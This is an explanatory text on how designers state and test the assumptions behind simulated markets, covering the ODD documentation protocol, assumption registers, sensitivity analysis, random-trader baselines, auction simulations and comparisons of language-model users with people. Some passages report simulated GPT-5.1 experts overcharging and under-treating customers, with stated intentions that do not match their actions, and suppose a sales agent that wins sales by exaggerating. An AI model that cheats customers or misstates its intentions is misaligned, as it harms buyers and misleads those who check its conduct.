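The hotel's buyers were synthetic too. For 43 of the 60, leaving without a booking counted as a loss, so they had reason to accept some deals that left them with negative surplus. Sellers could ask questions in only two rounds, so they had little chance to exploit a buyer's budget. Even a precise finding that the ban on budget questions had no effect might therefore mean only that there was little exploitation in this simulation for the ban to prevent.

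The study is a company preprint, so outside reviewers may not have examined it. However, the researchers withdrew a result that had favoured their own rules, and released the prompts, run records and analysis script so others can repeat the checks.

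## Methods for stating and testing the assumptions of a simulated market

The hotel researchers applied their four checks after they had a result. With other methods, a designer can find out earlier which assumptions a result depends on. The designer can write the assumptions down, change them, replace the agents with simpler ones, or compare the simulation with real people.

### Describing a simulation so that others can rebuild it

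Ecologists began to use agent-based models widely in the 1990s, and their papers often left out details that other researchers needed to rebuild a model. The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), first published in 2006, is a fixed outline for describing such models. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, give the latest version, which has seven parts. For a simulated market, they would contain the following:

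1. Purpose and patterns: the question, such as whether a new pricing rule raises prices, and the real-world patterns by which to judge the model.
2. Entities, state variables and scales: the buyers, sellers and goods, what the program records about each, and how much time a step represents.
3. Process overview and scheduling: who acts, and in what order.
4. Design concepts: eleven topics, including learning, randomness and what agents can observe.
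5. Initialization: the state of the market at the start.
6. Input data: outside data the program reads, such as hourly demand.
7. Submodels: the full rules, for example how a seller changes its price.

According to Grimm and colleagues, the most important design concept is the distinction between behaviour the designer imposes and behaviour that arises from the agents' own decisions. In Bower and Bunn's electricity market, for example, the generators' sales targets would have had to be classed as imposed.

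Modellers also tend to describe the model they have in mind instead of the code. Grimm and colleagues suggest the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". They now encourage authors to explain the reason for each choice and to point readers to the relevant code. This makes descriptions long. A typical one takes 5 to 10 pages, and those of complex models, such as some power-market models, exceed 30. Long descriptions often end up in a supplement that reviewers may not read carefully.

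*Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and Calabrese, 2025) offers some evidence that ODD, combined with a standard programming language for such models, can make replication easier and faster. But ODD relies on ordinary prose, which two readers can interpret differently. *VISA* (He, 2026) replaces the prose with eight tables of symbols. One table lists the facts each agent can observe about each of the others. Nineteen consistency rules then catch gaps, such as a behaviour that never appears in the schedule. *VISA* reports rebuilding two published models in another programming language from their tables. The tables could also describe a third model, but a proprietary software library and missing data prevented a rebuild.

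Neither format can show that an assumption is false. A seller's table can be complete and consistent even if no real buyer behaves in the way described.

### One overlooked instruction

Language-model agents need further documentation because their behaviour depends on the exact text they receive. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) add sections to ODD for the model version, the wording and order of the prompt, what the agent remembers, and how the program turns an answer into an action. They also ask what happens when the program cannot read an answer. In a market, a seller whose answer is unreadable might keep its old price or miss the round, and this difference could change the results.

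To show why such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 copies of a language model meet in pairs and each choose one of two letters, M or Q. A pair gains points for choosing the same letter and loses points otherwise, so the group tends to settle on one letter. They ran their best reconstruction 20 times, and 7 runs (35 per cent) settled on M. They then made seven variants, each with one change. Six of these, including one that listed the agent's memories in a different order, settled on M in 30 to 55 per cent of runs.

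In the original study, the model answers as an outside observer predicting what a player will choose, a detail the paper states but a reader could easily miss. When Downes and colleagues had a different model answer as the player, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times as fast. Because the model also changed, this does not show that the original result was fragile.

Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted the change. Without any history, a single agent chose M 68 per cent of the time as an observer and 59 per cent as a player, yet players in a group chose M every time. Similarly, a designer who tests a shopping agent only on single purchases could fail to predict how a market full of its copies would behave.

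Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents. None fully specified its main call to the model, and 77 per cent of the scored details of how prompts were built and answers handled were at least partly unspecified. Only one person did the scoring, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Some gaps may be harmless. In the letter game, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were unreadable to the program, and changing how it handled them left the result at 7 runs in 20.

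### A register of assumptions

An assumption register pairs each of the designer's assumptions with a plausible alternative and the result that would change under it. This shows which conclusions depend on each assumption, whereas a description only lists the assumptions.

Consider a market where two sellers offer the same product at a cost of 4, and every buyer will pay up to 10. Buyers compare prices, so the Nash price is 4. Three rows of its register could look like this:

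| Assumption | Plausible alternative | Result that would change |
|---|---|---|
| Every buyer compares both prices | 60 per cent take the first offer they see, and each seller comes first half the time | The average price rises from 4 to 7.60 |
| Sellers never leave the market | Each seller has fixed costs and closes if it cannot cover them | One seller closes, and the other raises its price from 4 to 10 |
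| The score adds buyers' and sellers' surplus | The score counts only buyers' surplus | A rule that lowers the price from 7 to 5 raises the score by 2 per sale instead of leaving it unchanged |

The figure of 7.60 follows from the profit each seller can guarantee itself. Thirty per cent of all buyers see a given seller first and do not compare, so it can always charge them 10 and earn 0.3 × 6 = 1.80 per buyer in the market. In equilibrium, both sellers vary their prices at random, and competition for the remaining buyers keeps each one's average profit at 1.80. Together they earn an average of 3.60 per sale, which added to the cost of 4 gives 7.60.

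In a more complicated market, the designer would fill in the last column by rerunning the simulation. Writing down the expected result first helps, because a surprise may reveal either a programming error or something new about the market. The register also helps the designer decide which real data to collect. Here, a designer interested in prices should find out how many buyers compare them before refining the estimate of sellers' costs.

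The method covers only assumptions that someone has noticed. The hotel researchers could have kept a careful register and still omitted the offer format that produced most of their first result. An outsider who tries to rebuild the simulation from its description may be more likely than its creators to find such an omission.

### Changing one assumption or several

Sensitivity analysis reruns a simulation with different values for its assumptions. Bower and Bunn did this when they lowered the large generators' sales targets and got higher prices. Changing one assumption at a time from a fixed starting point takes the fewest runs. Downes and colleagues used this method with eight versions of their game, for a total of 160 runs. A full factorial design, which tries every combination, would have needed 64 versions and 1,280 runs for six choices with two options each.

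The extra runs can detect interactions, where the effect of one assumption depends on another. Erlei and Meub varied several features of their simulated market for expert services, including whether consumers could recognise experts from earlier rounds. The table shows the total income of all participants over 16 rounds.

| Experts' stated objective | Consumers can verify the treatment | Income without recognition | Income with recognition | Change |
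|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | No | 244 | 155 | −89 |
| None | No | 234 | 322 | +88 |
| Own payoff | Yes | 158 | 201 | +43 |
| None | Yes | 129 | 242 | +113 |

Changing only recognition lowers income when starting from the first row but raises it when starting from any other row. A researcher who tested one starting row, or looked only at the average change of +39, would miss this difference.

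This interaction may not be real, because the mix of big and small problems may have differed between conditions. Giving every condition the same sequence of problems would rule this out.

Full factorial designs soon become too large, since ten assumptions with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Designers can run a selected fraction instead. For example, four well-chosen combinations of three such assumptions are enough to estimate each one's separate effect, but each estimate also includes any interaction between the other two.

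### Training in many versions of a market

Sensitivity analysis shows how a result changes, but it does not make a trained agent cope with the change. Domain randomisation tries to do this by training the agent in many versions of the simulation with different settings. The designer can look for the policy with the best average or the one with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \min_k J_k(\pi)$$

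Here $J_k(\pi)$ is what policy $\pi$ earns in version *k* of the market, and $w_k$ is the weight the designer gives to that version.

The two can lead to different prices for the seller in the earlier example, whose cost is 4 and whose rival charges 7. A share *q* of buyers take the first offer, which is always this seller's, and the rest compare prices. Suppose training gives equal weight to three versions, with *q* at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The table gives the seller's profit per buyer.

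| Policy | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.9 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 10 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 5.40 | 3.40 | 1.20 |
| Charge just under 7 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Charge 10 for the first of ten rounds, then keep the better price | 2.82 | 3.60 | 5.40 | 3.94 | 2.82 |

Among fixed prices, 10 is best on average and just under 7 is best in the worst case. The last policy has the highest average because it uses one round to identify which market it is in. That round makes it do slightly worse than the low price when *q* is 0.2. An agent can learn this policy only if it has some memory of earlier rounds.

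The choice of versions is an assumption too. If the designer leaves out the version with *q* at 0.9, charging 10 earns only 2.40 on average, and the low price becomes the better fixed price by that measure too. Domain randomisation also cannot prepare an agent for something missing from every version. For example, a seller will not learn to avoid returns if no simulated buyer can return a product.

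### Traders who bid at random

Agents in a simulated market may look clever when the trading rules produce most of the result. Replacing them with agents that act at random gives a baseline. Gode and Sunder (1993) did this in a double auction in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. Buyers bid at random but never above what the good was worth to them, and sellers never asked for less than their cost. The market still achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

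In a simplified version of the market, suppose every seller has a cost of 4 and every buyer values the good at 10. The program repeatedly picks a buyer and a seller. The buyer bids a random amount from 0 to 10, the seller asks for a random amount from 4 to 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Otherwise they can try again later. Every trade creates a surplus of 6, so if the market stays open long enough, the random traders obtain all the possible gains.

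In successful trades, the ask averages 6 and the bid averages 8, so the price averages 7 if it is whichever offer came first. Random traders in this version pay 7 on average whether there are more sellers or more buyers, but the competitive price is 4 when there are more sellers and 10 when there are more buyers.

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) made this kind of objection to Gode and Sunder's original study. They showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average prices can be far from the competitive level, by an amount that follows from the shapes of the two curves. They concluded that prices had appeared to converge only because of the markets Gode and Sunder chose. Traders with a simple learning rule came significantly closer to human results.

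Individual prices can vary widely even when their average is about right. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, compared typical trading periods and found that prices had a standard deviation of 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with traders who estimated from past offers which prices others would accept.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that the market's rules alone produce the high efficiency. A real exchange has no information about what a good is worth to each buyer, so it cannot stop buyers from paying more than that. The ban on losses is therefore part of the traders' behaviour. When Gode and Sunder removed it, their random traders no longer reached efficient outcomes. Their baseline is still useful, but it measures only what the rules achieve among traders that never trade at a loss.

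Whether traders can try again also matters. In the simplified market, a single attempt leads to a trade only 30 per cent of the time, because the buyer bids above 4 in 60 per cent of cases and matches the ask in half of those. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that when traders do not keep drawing new offers, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning then raises efficiency sharply, whereas with repeated draws it lowers efficiency slightly. A researcher could therefore conclude that intelligence matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the trading procedure allows repeated draws.

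Random traders can also explain some results that look psychological. A price ceiling above the competitive price should make no difference in theory, but it does in laboratory experiments. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) reproduced many, but not all, of these effects with random traders. In the simplified market with too many sellers, a ceiling of 8 limits both bids and asks and lowers the average price from 7 to 6, although the competitive price is 4.

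The random-trader baseline is most useful for testing claims about efficiency in a double auction. If language models obtain 97 per cent of the possible gains and random traders obtain 96, little of the result is due to the models' abilities. The baseline is a poor guide to prices or to how buyers and sellers divide the surplus. *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022) likewise concludes that some market outcomes hardly depend on traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. The realism tests for simulated stock markets have a related weakness, since random traders can pass some of them.

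### Letting strategies compete

A strategy that does well against rivals with fixed strategies may fail when those rivals can switch to others. Tran and Yu use cloned markets to show how rivals respond to a single forced price cut. Empirical game-theoretic analysis instead compares whole strategies. The researcher selects a few strategies, simulates every combination of them, and treats the average profits from each combination as the payoffs of a game.

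Suppose two sellers can each be patient, which means keeping the price high, or aggressive, which means undercutting. The simulation gives these average profits for the seller in the left-hand column:

| | Against a patient rival | Against an aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Aggressive | 5.0 | 0.5 |

If everyone is patient, an aggressive seller earns more, and if everyone is aggressive, a patient one does. Neither strategy can therefore take over completely. If *p* is the share of patient sellers, both strategies earn the same when

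$$3p + 1.5(1-p) = 5p + 0.5(1-p)$$

This gives *p* = 1/3. The mixture is stable because aggressive sellers earn less than patient ones when they make up more than two thirds of the market, and more when they make up less. Each seller earns 2 on average, but would earn 3 if all sellers were patient. An aggressive seller tested only against a patient rival would have earned 5.

Errors in the simulation's payoff estimates can change the mix of patient and aggressive sellers. If a patient seller earns 0.8 against an aggressive rival rather than the estimated 1.5, the share of patient sellers falls from 33 to 13 per cent. If it earns less than 0.5, no seller stays patient.

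A missing strategy can also overturn the result. For example, a third kind of seller might start with a high price and match any cut, earning 3 against patient rivals and 1.8 against aggressive ones. Against the mixture it would earn 3 × 1/3 + 1.8 × 2/3 = 2.2, more than the existing sellers, so some of them would switch. Researchers can search for such strategies by training a new agent against the current mixture, adding it to the game and repeating the process. This search finds only strategies that the training method can learn, so it can miss profitable ones, such as the price war that the language models never discovered.

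The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents and strategies. With ten interchangeable agents and five strategies, there are 1,001, and each needs enough runs to average out chance. There are about 26 million with 48 agents and seven strategies, which match the numbers of bidders and bidder types in AuctionNet. Researchers then have to simulate only some of the combinations or use a smaller market, and either choice adds another assumption.

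### Comparing auction designs in simulation

These methods suit government auctions of radio spectrum, because a single auction can involve billions of dollars and the government cannot easily repeat it. In its incentive auction of 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the spectrum to mobile companies. To buy the rights, it offered stations successively lower prices, and a station could drop out and stay on the air. A computer program checked whether the stations that stayed on the air would fit into the remaining channels.

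*Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) later simulated this part of the auction to compare its rules with alternatives. Stations' values are private, so such a simulation needs a model of what each station is worth to its owner. It also needs an assumption about bidding, and the simplest is that owners keep each station in the auction until the price falls below its value. That is a good strategy for an owner with one station, but an owner with several may do better by withholding one.

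For example, suppose the government needs to buy any two of four stations. One owner has two stations worth 2 each, and two other owners have one station each, worth 4 and 8. If everyone bids simply, the stations worth 8 and 4 drop out as the price falls, and the government buys the other two for 4 each. Their owner makes a profit of 4. If this owner withholds one station, the auction stops when the station worth 8 drops out, and the government pays 8 for each of the remaining two. The owner then sells only one station but makes a profit of 6. A simulation with simple bidders would predict a total cost of 8, half of the 16 the government would pay if the owner withheld a station.

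Learning agents can discover such strategies without the designer scripting them. D'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a change to the rules of a clock auction, in which prices rise while bidders state what they would buy. The change substantially altered the outcomes because the bidders adjusted their behaviour in complex ways. A simulation that kept the bidders' old strategies would not have shown this effect.

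Learning agents can be difficult to use well in simulated auctions. The simulation's designer has to simplify the auction enough for agents to learn it without removing private information or differences between bidders. It can be hard to tell whether the agents have finished learning, and the same auction can have several equilibria, so training runs can end in different outcomes. If half the runs end with revenue of 100 and half with 60, the average is 80, which no run produced. Reporting each outcome separately would be more useful to a government planning an auction than reporting the average.

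### Comparing simulated users with people

Simulated customers can resemble real ones in some respects but not others. In the expert market, Erlei and Meub gave GPT-5.1 a task that other researchers had given to people, so readers can compare how the model and the people reacted to the same change. The table shows what happened without verification when consumers became able to recognise experts from earlier rounds. The instructions in the last two columns apply to the experts.

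| Result without → with recognition | People | GPT-5.1, no stated objective | GPT-5.1, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers who visited an expert | 73% → 85% | 77% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Under-treatment of big problems | 73% → 64% | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| Overcharging | 79% → 62% | 62% → 100% | 99% → 95% |
| Price paid | 5.35 → 5.80 | 4.66 → 4.63 | 3.95 → 4.11 |

The simulated consumers matched people well on participation, which rose by 10 to 12 points in all three groups. The simulated experts matched people much less well. Recognition reduced overcharging by 17 points among people but raised it by 38 points among simulated experts with no stated objective. A separate analysis of those experts' intentions shows a fall of about 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with that rise. A platform could reasonably use this simulation to predict participation but should not use it to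 predict fraud.

Designers usually want to know what a change will do, so it matters more that simulated users reproduce the effect of the change than that they match the starting level. By that standard, El and Zou's simulated customers did well, and the best simulated shoppers in *UserArena* did somewhat less well. These results come from different tasks, so they don't show how accurate simulated users are in general.

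A simulation can also match averages without predicting individuals. If 60 per cent of both real and simulated users accept an offer, but their decisions are otherwise unrelated, a simulated user agrees with its real counterpart only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Such a simulation may be good enough to forecast total sales, but it would be nearly useless for training an agent to decide which customer should get which offer.

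The format of a simulated user's description can matter as much as its content. Downes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ye and others that presented the same personal details as prose, a list or a table. Changing the format changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points with one model but by only about 1 point with another. A comparison between simulated users and people therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and the designer should repeat it after changing either.

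Laboratory participants are an imperfect standard too. They know they are in an experiment and usually play for small sums. Their published results may also be in a language model's training data, so a close match could partly reflect memorization. Comparing the model with new participants, under rules that no earlier study used, would reduce that risk.

### Introducing an agent in stages

Some assumptions can only be properly tested in the real market. Before giving a new agent any control, a company can run it in shadow mode, where the agent receives live information and records what it would do while the existing system makes the decisions. This can reveal missing data, slow responses or absurd prices without risking money. As with paper trading, nobody reacts to the agent's decisions, so its predicted profits remain uncertain.

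The agent can then handle a small part of the business within limits on prices and losses, as Alibaba's experimental bidders did. If it stays within those limits, the company can measure its effect with an A/B test. But a positive result can be misleading when the two groups compete for the same customers.

Suppose 100 sellers on a platform make 1,000 sales a day, or 10 each. The platform gives ten of them a new sales agent, and each of those sellers now makes 12 sales. If total demand has not changed, the other 90 have 880 sales left, or about 9.8 each. A test comparing the two groups therefore shows a gain of 23 per cent. If the platform then gives the agent to everyone, each seller is back to 10 sales and the gain disappears.

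A platform can avoid this problem by introducing the agent in whole cities whose customers and sellers rarely trade with other cities. It can then measure whether total sales rise and whether prices or complaints change. The comparison is less precise because customers in one city share the same weather, events and competitors, so ten cities provide closer to ten independent observations than to many thousands.

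A short trial can measure an agent's effect on the current market, but it can miss how customers and rivals later react. An agent that wins sales by exaggerating may look successful for a week, before customers have received their products, returned them and decided whether to buy again. Rivals need time to notice lost sales and respond, and some may close or adopt similar software. Only continued monitoring after launch can measure how the agent performs once the other participants have adapted.
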